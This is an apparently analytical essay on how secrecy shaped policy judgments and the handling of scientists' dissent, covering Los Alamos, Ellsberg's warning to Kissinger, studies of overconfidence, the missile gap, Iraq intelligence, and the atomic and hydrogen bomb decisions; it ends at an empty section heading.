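General Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". He thought each person should know everything needed for their own job and nothing else, and that this would also keep them focused on their work. But Oppenheimer wanted the scientists at Los Alamos to discuss one another's problems. In April 1943, newcomers heard a series of lectures on what they were building and how it might work. The laboratory later held a regular colloquium for its scientific staff.

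Groves disliked the colloquium but tolerated it. In return, he had a laboratory on an isolated mesa, behind a fence, with censored mail and restricted contact with the project's other sites. This isolation allowed relatively open discussion inside Los Alamos. The compromise did not satisfy Edward Condon, the laboratory's associate director, who resigned after about six weeks, partly because he thought the security policy would hamper the work.

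Oppenheimer's side could point to implosion, the use of explosives to squeeze the bomb's fuel from all sides. Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist, argued for it in the April 1943 discussions, when most of his colleagues preferred to fire one piece of fuel into another. In 1944 the laboratory found that this simpler method would not work with plutonium made in reactors, and implosion became essential. Neddermeyer might have had the idea in a more divided laboratory, but only if he knew how the bomb was supposed to work.

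Groves could cite Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall in defense of compartmentalization. Both were physicists at Los Alamos who gave the Soviets detailed descriptions of the implosion bomb, and the colloquium may have added to what they knew. But Fuchs worked on implosion himself, so he would have had much of the same information even under a strict need-to-know rule. Ending the colloquium also would not have stopped David Greenglass, a machinist outside the scientific staff, who passed on details of the explosive parts he helped to make.

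The openness at Los Alamos did not extend to Oak Ridge. Segrè recognized the danger there because he knew what the Los Alamos scientists knew and then saw the plant himself. Safety work often needs people who can move between compartments like this, and a spy in such a job can do unusual harm. George Koval, who gave the Soviets details of the initiator, the device that starts the bomb's chain reaction, had joined the project as a radiation officer at Oak Ridge. A program can vet such people closely and keep their number small, but having fewer of them makes it less likely to notice a danger that spans two compartments.

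## Access to secrets and unwarranted confidence

An official with access to many compartments is better placed than most to put scattered facts together, but she may also start to discount people who lack that access. Their warnings then fail at the fourth step, because she hears them but gives them no weight. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans before he leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971, said he had seen this happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself.

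### Ellsberg's warning

In late 1968 Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, was helping Henry Kissinger, soon to be President Nixon's national security adviser, prepare options for Vietnam. In his memoir *Secrets*, Ellsberg recalls telling Kissinger that he would soon receive fifteen or twenty clearances higher than top secret. He predicted that Kissinger would be exhilarated by the new information, then feel like a fool for having written about foreign policy for years without knowing it existed. After about two weeks he would get used to having it and start to think everyone else was a fool. Ellsberg said it would take him two or three years to learn how often the secret material was incomplete or wrong.

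In the meantime he would find it hard to learn from anyone without the same clearances. Whenever such a person advised him, he would wonder whether they would say the same if they knew what he knew, and this was so tiring that he would eventually stop listening. He would also have to mislead these people about what he knew, so he would focus on the impression he was making instead of what they told him.

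Ellsberg published this account more than thirty years after the conversation. He had thought the speech through beforehand, and he was apparently still telling the story at a conference in 2010, according to Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010). The Nation's reviewer, in *Who Will Tell the People?*, admired the memoir but questioned how well Ellsberg understood his relations with other people. His warning is therefore best treated as three hypotheses that researchers can test separately: people overrate information because it is secret, more information raises their confidence faster than their accuracy, and people with access dismiss the arguments of people without it.

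### The effect of a secret label

Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, tested the first claim. In one experiment, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave secret information more weight than public information. In another, people read documents from the State Department and the National Security Council, and rated them higher in quality when they were presented as secret. The documents were two real policy papers from 1995 about whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries, as the researchers explained in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* in The New York Times. People also tended to think a decision was wiser when the information behind it was labelled secret, even though the information was the same.

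Governments do hide some of their best information, so a reader who knows nothing else about a report might reasonably give it extra credit for being secret. But an agency may classify a poor report to protect its source. The experiments measured how a secrecy label affected people reading a few documents, and officials who read such documents every day may learn to ignore the label. Ellsberg thought they did after two or three years, but many political appointees have left office by then.

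### Confidence and accuracy

In the classic experiment on the second claim, which did not involve secrets, Stuart Oskamp (1965) gave 32 people, eight of them clinical psychologists, a real patient's case history in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 questions about the patient and estimated how likely they were to be right. Between the first instalment and the last, their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while their accuracy rose from 26% to 28%. Guessing would have given them 20%. In a similar experiment, eight horse-race handicappers all grew more confident as they received more data about each race, but their average accuracy stayed flat.

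Oskamp's judges were not told how accurate they were. In a geopolitical forecasting tournament that the US intelligence agencies' research arm ran from 2011 to 2015, participants received scores. As they got more information, their confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate.

National security officials tend to be overconfident when they judge probabilities by intuition. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 60,000 probability judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials, most of them students at staff colleges in North America and Europe. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have done better if they had made every judgment with less certainty. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. The judgments were survey answers, not finished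 intelligence reports, and members of the public recruited online were about as overconfident. The results are therefore good evidence that a career in national security does not cure overconfidence, but they don't show that access to secrets causes it.

In the largest study of actual intelligence forecasts with numerical probabilities, the analysts' main fault was instead underconfidence, especially on hard questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts got the direction right 94% of the time. Their average squared error was 0.074, where 0 is perfect. Giving the overall rate at which the predicted events happened as every forecast would have scored 0.240.

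*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same researchers, examined whether easy questions could explain such a record and found no support for the idea. In *Policy Options*, they pointed out that it is difficult to be overconfident when you are usually right. Their preferred explanation was accountability. The analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers, and knew that a mistake on an important question would have serious consequences.

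The study covered one unit, and other studies have had different results. According to Friedman, Nicholas Miller found that American estimates of nuclear proliferation were at first quite overconfident and improved with time, while Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. Even so, the Canadian result rules out the strongest version of Ellsberg's claim, that access to secrets inevitably makes people overconfident. Ellsberg was also warning a policymaker. Analysts have to show their forecasts to a critical manager before anyone else reads them, but a national security adviser may face no such check.

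### Forecasters without clearances

If secret information is as valuable as it seems to the people who have it, they should predict events better than people who rely on the news. In November 2013, Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read intercepted communications. Many people have repeated the figure since.

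The evidence is weaker than the figure makes it seem. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler work for Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the winning team. They explain that a later government study compared that team with a classified prediction market in which analysts bet on events. Over 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the team's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market. But that method was an algorithm that pooled answers from ordinary and elite forecasters, gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result towards 0 or 100%. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept that nobody has data comparing individual top forecasters with individual analysts.

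A review by the consultancy Arb, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), concluded that the algorithm accounted for part of the margin. The two groups did about equally well when both used prediction markets, and a simple average of the public forecasters' answers did notably worse than the analysts' market.

A draw would still be disappointing given the analysts' access to intercepts and satellites, but the result is hard to interpret. The analysts who took part were volunteers, and the commentary *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is* (2019) suggested that they may have been better forecasters than their colleagues. On the other hand, a classified market has few traders, and some of them may have been betting on subjects outside their specialities. The tournament also needed questions whose answers would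 become public, so it is a poor guide to questions about things a government is hiding, such as how many missiles it has.

Ellsberg's testimony is still the most direct evidence for the third claim, that people with access dismiss outsiders. The nearest experiments concern power. In 2011 Kelly See, Elizabeth Morrison and two colleagues reported four studies in which people with more power took less advice, apparently because they were more confident. In the one study that also found a difference in accuracy, the powerful participants were less accurate. Clearances and power often go together, and nobody has separated their effects.

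### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. A secret report to President Eisenhower soon warned that the United States was falling behind. By the summer of 1958, Ellsberg later wrote, the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. Ellsberg and his colleagues at RAND worked 70-hour weeks on the threat, and at least two of them didn't join the pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect from it.

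The missile gap was in America's favour. Eisenhower had doubted the alarming estimates, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but the flights were secret and he did not publish their findings. Satellite photographs, which very few people could see, then settled the question. In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Ellsberg remembered the number as four, against about 40 American missiles, according to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay based largely on his later book *The Doomsday Machine*. In October a Pentagon official made the American lead public.

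Secret information led to this mistake and later corrected it. Ellsberg had believed in the gap because of "highly classified official information", and he had no reason to think that better evidence existed at a classification level he could not access. Besides the number of missiles, the photographs showed that the Soviets could have built many more in those years and had chosen not to, which undermined the assumption that they were preparing a surprise attack. An analyst who knew only the top secret estimates could not have made that inference, however carefully he reasoned.

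The false belief in a missile gap probably brought forward the building and stockpiling of American missiles by less than the roughly five years that *Are you really in a race?* suggests. The belief made a build-up easier to defend, but Eisenhower had already given the first American intercontinental missile top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik, and the Kennedy administration deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after it knew there was no gap.

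### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged, in a classified estimate for Congress, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the estimate's key judgments either overstated the underlying reports or were not supported by them. The committee blamed groupthink, among other things. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons.

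Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one man, an Iraqi engineer in Germany with the code name Curveball. German intelligence handled him and would not let American officers question him. It passed what he said to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports without checking whether he was reliable. He admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

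The only American official to meet Curveball before the war came away with concerns in 2000, and in the autumn of 2002 a German official warned a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The rules and habits that protect sources kept these doubts from most of the analysts who used his reports. The Senate committee found that the agencies were too inclined to withhold information about human sources, even from analysts who needed it. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, presented Curveball's claims to the United Nations in February 2003 without knowing about the doubts.

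Warnings about Curveball faced obstacles besides source protection. The division chief told the commission that he had passed on the German warning, but the CIA's two most senior officials did not recall hearing it. When the American who had met Curveball raised his concerns again just before Powell's speech, a CIA official replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or hadn't said.

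Secrecy about sources also made the evidence look more plentiful than it was. The commission found that repetition in the President's daily briefings made it seem that many reports confirmed one another, when there were very few sources. Suppose an official starts with even odds that a weapon exists, and one informant's claim that it does should raise the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If she reads three of his reports and thinks they come from independent sources, she will raise the odds to 4³ to 1, or 64 to 1, and be 98% sure.

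Now suppose an outside inspector brings evidence that favours the opposite conclusion by 3 to 1. An official who had counted the informant once would drop to 57% confidence. An official who had counted him three times could give the inspector's evidence its full weight and still be more than 95% sure. To the inspector, she would seem to have stopped listening. Some of what Ellsberg described as dismissing outsiders may therefore come from overrating the secrets, and asking officials to be more open-minded would not fix that.

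UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles by the time of the invasion. There was some reason to discount this, because Iraq had hidden weapons from earlier inspectors. Many people with no access to secrets also believed that Iraq still had weapons, and some people with access got important points right. The CIA's main evidence of a revived nuclear program was Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes, which the agency thought were meant for enriching uranium. The Energy Department's specialists doubted this. They had better technical knowledge than the CIA's analysts, but no secret information that the analysts lacked.

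### When access justifies deference

The case for deferring to people with access is strongest when the question is about something only secret methods can observe. An American in 1961 could not have learned from newspapers how many missiles the Soviets had. The case is weaker when the question is what a government will do next, which may depend on decisions its leaders haven't made yet.

Even on a question of hidden fact, deference makes sense only if someone has checked where the information came from. An official who relies on a secret report should be able to find out how many independent sources it has and whether anyone who dealt with them had doubts. It also helps if the people who produce the judgments record how accurate they were, as Mandel and Barnes did for the Canadian analysts, but few agencies do. Without a record, it is hard to tell whether people who claim superior knowledge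 have it or have only grown more confident, as Oskamp's judges did when they read more pages.

People should also defer to someone who holds a secret only on matters the secret concerns. A secret about a rival's progress may affect whether a risky test is worth running, but it does not affect whether a valve will hold. An official who answers an engineer's objection to the valve with "if you knew what I know" has not addressed the objection. The same limit applies to the head of an AI company who knows about unreleased models.

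Outsiders can check secret work only if the government clears them to see it. In July 1971, after Ellsberg's leak, the Harvard economist Francis Bator wrote to Kissinger asking him not to restrict the clearances of "the right set of outsiders", a group that included Bator himself (Davis, 1971, *Francis Bator Writes on Security Clearances*). Kissinger called his views timely and welcome. But an official who chooses the outsiders can pick people who already agree with him. Outsiders with full access can also be wrong, as the CIA's Team B exercise showed in 1976.

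Ellsberg had proposed another check at the meeting where he gave his warning. He wanted Kissinger to put the same questions about Vietnam to each agency separately, so that the President would see their disagreements rather than a single confident answer. Kissinger agreed, and by February 1969 he had more than 500 pages of replies. The military commanders were much more optimistic than the CIA and the Pentagon's civilians. Yet even by the optimists' figures, it would take more than eight years to bring the contested population under the South Vietnamese government's control, and by the pessimists' figures more than thirteen. All the agencies agreed that the enemy could replace its losses indefinitely.

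These replies came from people with access to secret information, so Kissinger could not learn from the exercise what outsiders might have added. Ellsberg then suggested more studies, including one of the harm that American bombing and artillery were doing to civilians. Kissinger said there had been enough questions for now, and nobody carried out the studies.

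## Scientists' dissent over the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb

The physicists who opposed using the atomic bomb in 1945 and building the hydrogen bomb in 1949 knew more about both weapons than almost anyone in government. Officials therefore had a harder time dismissing them than they would an outsider, who can be told that she would think differently if she knew the secrets. The physicists still lost both arguments. Most of their written objections in 1945 never reached President Truman, and he decided against the objections he received in 1949.

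People often confuse three kinds of objection. *Moral dissent* is the claim that an act would be wrong even if it went as planned. *Strategic dissent* is the claim that the act would leave the country worse off because of how others would respond, for example by starting an arms race. A *technical warning* is a claim about what a machine or process will physically do, such as leak, fail or explode too early. Boisjoly's objection to launching Challenger was technical, but the scientists' dissent over nuclear weapons was mostly moral and strategic.

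### Bohr, Roosevelt and Churchill

In 1941 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told President Roosevelt that scientists in Britain also advised their government on how to use an atomic bomb. Roosevelt decided to leave such questions to a small committee of senior officials, and Bush told the atomic scientists not to discuss policy. Ord thinks this was a big mistake. He argues that much of the most insightful thinking about atomic policy came from the scientists, partly because the politicians spent so little time on it.

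The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, so that the three countries could agree on how to control it. Early in 1944 Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, took the idea to Roosevelt, who seemed sympathetic and wanted to know what Churchill thought. Churchill angrily rejected it when he met Bohr, as Byers recounts in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (2002). Roosevelt met Bohr in August and again seemed encouraging. But in September he and Churchill signed a memorandum that rejected the proposal and called for inquiries into Bohr, to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

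Einstein suggested going around the two leaders by writing to scientists he and Bohr knew in other countries. Bohr refused because it would have broken wartime security rules. His argument had failed even though it had reached the two people who could act on it. Ord thinks there was little to lose by trying Bohr's plan, since Soviet spies had already obtained the technology. The historian David Holloway has argued that Stalin would still have wanted a bomb of his own.

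### The Franck report

Leo Szilard, a physicist at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, had helped bring the possibility of a bomb to Roosevelt's attention in 1939. In March 1945 he wrote a memorandum for the President about the dangers of a world with many such bombs, and Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard. Roosevelt died on 12 April with Einstein's letter unopened on his desk, according to Byers.

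On 28 May Szilard saw James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make Secretary of State. As Szilard remembered it, Byrnes thought that having the bomb would make the Russians more manageable, and that Congress would want to know what its two billion dollars had bought. Byrnes refused to show the memorandum to Truman, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

Byrnes also sat on the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had formed to advise on the bomb. The four scientists on its advisory panel were Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. On 1 June the committee agreed to recommend using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Byers follows historians who believe that Byrnes saw Truman later that day and that Truman made his decision then.

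The next day Compton briefed the Chicago staff about the committee, which led to a flurry of activity, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. He apparently did not tell them what the committee had recommended, and seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, began working on a question it had already answered.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), finished on 11 June, proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves. The United States could then use the bomb against Japan, perhaps after an ultimatum, if those nations and the American public approved.

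Franck and colleagues opposed a surprise atomic attack on Japan on strategic grounds. If nations could agree to control nuclear weapons, such an attack would destroy the trust an agreement needed. If they could not, an arms race was coming, and the United States would do better to delay it by not revealing that the bomb worked. The group expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, though spies had helped it.

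Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. The Nuclear Museum reports that one of Stimson's aides falsely told him Stimson was away, and Franck gave the report to an assistant. Byers thinks Compton meant his covering memorandum to blunt the report's effect. In it, Compton told Stimson that the report did not mention the lives the bomb might save, although it did. Army censors later inked out parts of every copy. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted it, remembered feeling surrounded by a "soundproof wall".

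Franck's group wanted a demonstration for the allies, to prepare for arms control after the war. The scientific panel instead considered whether one would make Japan surrender, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016). On 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), the panel's four scientists concluded that it would not and wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also told Stimson that their colleagues disagreed about this, and that they had no special competence in political or military questions.

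In 1954 Oppenheimer said that the panel "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan", including whether an invasion was really inevitable. So the panel, which was best placed to weigh the Franck report, answered a question the report did not raise and lacked the facts to answer it.

### A memorandum, a poll and a petition

Ralph Bard, the Undersecretary of the Navy, joined in the Interim Committee's recommendation but then had second thoughts. On 27 June he wrote to Stimson, in *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb* (Bard, 1945), that Japan should have two or three days' warning. He suggested that American envoys meet Japanese representatives on the China coast, tell them about the bomb and the Soviet position, and give whatever assurances the President was willing to make about the Emperor. He thought nobody could judge the plan's chances without trying it.

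Stimson was open to part of this. On 2 July he advised Truman to warn Japan and to consider letting it keep its monarchy. But the Allies' Potsdam Declaration of 26 July did not mention the Emperor or a new kind of weapon. Bard changed very little, even though he had access, a sympathetic reader and a practical proposal.

In mid-July Farrington Daniels, who directed the Chicago laboratory, polled its scientists at Compton's suggestion. Section chiefs showed the questions to members of their groups, who voted by putting a number in an envelope. About two-thirds of those eligible took part, and Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*.

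| Option | Votes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in war | 16 | 11% |
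| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides could cite this result, because about 85% wanted something other than the most effective military use, but 87% accepted full use if Japan did not surrender first. It is unclear whether the most popular option meant bombing a city, since Daniels did not define a "military demonstration".

In the first version of his petition, dated 3 July, Szilard demanded that the United States not use the bomb on Japan at all. He asked colleagues to sign on "purely moral considerations" (Szilard, 1945, *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller*), and 59 people did. In the more moderate final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, he and 69 others asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan knew the detailed terms of surrender and had refused them. If those conditions were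 met, they asked him to make the decision himself in light of his moral responsibilities.

Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it to Groves through his deputy, Kenneth Nichols. Groves kept it until August, then sent it to Stimson's office, where an assistant filed it as secret. By then it was nearly too late, because on 25 July the War Department had ordered the Air Forces to drop the first bomb as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August. Ord names Byrnes as the obstacle, possibly confusing the petition with Szilard's visit in May.

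The Army also kept the petition from spreading. Many people at Oak Ridge were willing to sign it before the authorities stopped it, arguing that it revealed the existence of a usable bomb. Many other employees could not have signed because they did not know what they were making. Even in Chicago, the Army told younger scientists to meet only in twos and threes, and some of them did not know that Franck and Szilard shared their worries.

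Edward Teller said decades later that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition at Los Alamos, arguing that scientists had no business meddling in politics. Teller's account may be self-serving, since Ord notes that in early July 1945 Teller suggested that using the bomb might help people see how terrible it was.

Groves was already looking for evidence against Szilard. On 4 July he wrote to Churchill's science adviser to ask about the adviser's old meeting with Szilard (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*, Groves, 1945). Someone later drew up two lists that sorted the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and gave the dates when many of them left. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with these details, thinks officials used the lists for retaliation. Few of the signers worked on weapons after the war, according to the Nuclear Museum, but some had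 moral objections and may have left by choice.

### Why so few people left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he feared a German bomb. In late 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its effort to build one, and he left that December. Security officers had meanwhile assembled a file suggesting that he was a spy. He showed that much of it was false, but he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and they heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Colleagues who had doubts about the project therefore could not tell from his departure that he shared them.

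Rotblat later described why others stayed. Some were curious whether the bomb would work and put off the moral question until after the test. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Most, he believed, had no strong scruples and were content to let someone else decide how to use the bomb. Feynman, who also stayed, said in a BBC interview shortly before his death that in the race to finish he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

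The project's leaders had also stopped thinking of Germany as essential to the work. In March 1945 the Under Secretary of War asked Groves whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. Groves said he had heard no rumours of it, and that backing out would ruin the reputations of everyone who had authorized the work. According to Groves's record, which Byers quotes, the two men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead.

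### Would Truman have decided differently in 1945?

The petition would probably not have stopped the bombing of Hiroshima even if it had reached Truman. He seems to have decided to use the bomb weeks before anyone signed the petition, and his advisers had already heard its main arguments. The historian Barton Bernstein has argued that American leaders never looked hard for a way to avoid using the bomb because they saw no reason to avoid it.

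Historians more critical of Truman do not think the petition had a much better chance of succeeding. Gar Alperovitz, for instance, has argued that the administration knew of other ways to end the war and wanted the bomb partly for its effect on the Soviet Union. If he is right, the scientists' moral appeal would have had to outweigh a diplomatic advantage that Byrnes, for one, wanted. Byers, who is sympathetic to Franck's group, also thinks its members probably did not expect to change the course of events.

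There is some evidence, however, that a clear account of the likely civilian deaths might have mattered to Truman in July, perhaps enough to change the target or delay the second bomb. On 25 July he wrote in his diary that he had told Stimson to aim at military objectives and not at women and children, which suggests that he did not fully understand what an atomic attack on Hiroshima would do. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he ordered a halt to further atomic attacks and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

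Suppressing dissent may have done more harm earlier. If Bush had asked the scientists for policy advice in 1942 or 1943, officials would have had time to study arms control and a demonstration before they had a bomb ready and a date in mind, though nobody can say what they would have concluded.

### The hydrogen bomb committee

After the war Congress put nuclear weapons under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it a General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, which included Fermi. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, some scientists, including Teller and Lawrence, pressed for a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. The commission asked the committee for advice.

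Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October, after hearing from diplomats, intelligence staff and military leaders. None supported a crash program. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that the Super had a better than even chance of working within five years, but that only a full test could show whether a design worked. Only the difficulty of delivering it would limit its power. In the same report, the members recommended more atomic weapons for battlefield use, so they were not opposed to nuclear weapons in general.

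They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the Super, which they said might become "a weapon of genocide". They also argued that American work on the Super would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with atomic bombs.

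In a separate opinion, Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge.

The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he could not conclude that the country should not go ahead. The committee's report mentions only his absence. Whether the others had seen Seaborg's letter became an issue at Oppenheimer's hearing in 1954, when critics treated Oppenheimer's handling of it as a sign that he had managed the committee's unanimity.

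The commission split as well. On 9 November its chairman, Lilienthal, sent Truman the views of all five commissioners, with the committee's report attached. *Memorandum for the President by the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (Lilienthal, 1949) records that Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed developing the Super at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about controlling such weapons, then develop the bomb if that failed and the Defense Department agreed. Dean thought renouncing the bomb might hand the Soviets a monopoly. Later that month Strauss wrote to Truman separately, urging him to give the Super the highest priority.

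### Truman's decision

Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. Acheson and Johnson disliked each other, and the three met only twice. In January 1950 Johnson sent Truman a paper from the Joint Chiefs of Staff in favour of development, without going through the other two, and Truman said it made a lot of sense.

Acheson had listened to the opponents. An aide, Gordon Arneson, recalled him saying after a talk with Oppenheimer that he had tried to follow the argument but could not see how anyone could "persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'". This remark is good evidence that he considered their strategic case and found it unconvincing. Truman had already made up his mind by the time Lilienthal spoke against the crash program in the brief final meeting on 31 January.

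In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), Truman announced that he had directed the commission to "continue" work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The order itself was only to determine whether the hydrogen bomb was feasible. His three advisers had seen a danger in this and asked, in a passage quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, whether a feasibility program would prejudge the larger decisions that came after it. The program did prejudge them, since Truman approved preparations for producing the bomb within six weeks.

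In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, Truman also asked that nobody release further official information without his approval, according to an archive's description of the letter (Truman, 1950, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*). His scientific advisers on the General Advisory Committee had recommended the opposite, declassifying enough for a public statement of policy, and the commissioners had told him that general discussion would give away no secrets.

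A senator had already mentioned the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, on television in November 1949, so the restriction hid the debate about the bomb more than its existence. In February 1950 twelve physicists, including Hans Bethe, publicly urged the government to promise never to use the bomb first. When *Scientific American* was about to print an article by Bethe that spring, the Atomic Energy Commission demanded cuts and had 3,000 copies burned, although he said the passages contained nothing secret.

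More debate might not have changed the decision. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity, and would have pressed on either way. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, thought Truman had still missed a chance by not first seeking an agreement to ban tests.

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, judged the committee's advice basically correct. He reasoned that the United States could have waited for the Soviets to move first and still have had enough atomic weapons to deter them. He and Sakharov can both be right, since restraint could have been safe for the United States even if it did not persuade Stalin.

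### The 1951 design

In 1949 the leading design for a hydrogen bomb would use the heat of an atomic bomb to start a fusion reaction in a mass of deuterium, a form of hydrogen. Its supporters hoped the reaction would then spread. Starting it would take tritium, a much scarcer form of hydrogen, which the country would have to make in reactors that could otherwise produce plutonium for atomic bombs. Calculations in 1950 suggested that the design would need far more tritium than its supporters had hoped and might still not work. According to Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950), it was "still impossible to say" that August whether any hydrogen bomb was feasible.

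Early in 1951 Stanislaw Ulam proposed using an atomic bomb to compress the fuel before it ignited, and Teller found a better way to compress it. Their design removed most of the doubt about feasibility and much of the concern about tritium. The Defense Department soon called for a fresh look at the whole effort because, as Foster put it in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, the developments were "so significant". The United States exploded a device based on the design on 1 November 1952, three years after the commission had told Truman that development would probably take at least three years.

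The new program did not answer Fermi and Rabi's moral objection, since a bomb of unlimited power is no less dangerous when it is easier to build, but the committee stopped resisting. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the program was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". His remark suggests that the moral and strategic case had relied on doubts about feasibility more than the dissenters realized. But Truman had made his decision and the Korean War had begun before the committee stopped resisting, so advisers also had other reasons to consider the question closed.

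A strategic argument returned in a narrower form in 1952, when Bush urged Acheson to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test. Bush argued that the test would end the chance of an agreement with the Soviet Union not to test such weapons. The test went ahead on schedule.

### Oppenheimer's hearing

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, now chaired by Lewis Strauss, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, who had passed Szilard's petition to Groves in 1945, signed the charges. Most of them concerned Oppenheimer's past friendships with Communists. Nichols also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds and of claiming that it was infeasible, that there were too few facilities and scientists to develop it, and that it was politically undesirable. Nichols did not distinguish Oppenheimer's ethics from his professional judgment of whether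 a design would work.

A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. It unanimously found him loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing and thought work on it would have started sooner if he had supported the program enthusiastically.

In June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one against restoring J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, a day before it would have expired anyway. The majority relied on his associations and on lies he had admitted telling security officers during the war, not on his advice about the hydrogen bomb. Henry Smyth, who had voted against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, dissented. In 2022 the Energy Secretary voided the decision because the process was flawed.

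Bush told the board at Oppenheimer's hearing that nobody should lose the right to serve the country for expressing strong opinions. Nearly 500 scientists at Los Alamos signed a protest. Advisers who read the charges could conclude that unwelcome advice might be used against them years later, especially if they had something to hide. Nobody knows how many less famous people decided to keep quiet, but some prominent scientists continued to speak out. Rabi, who succeeded Oppenheimer as the committee's chairman, testified for him, and Bethe went on advising the government and arguing for a ban on nuclear tests.

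### The two cases, step by step

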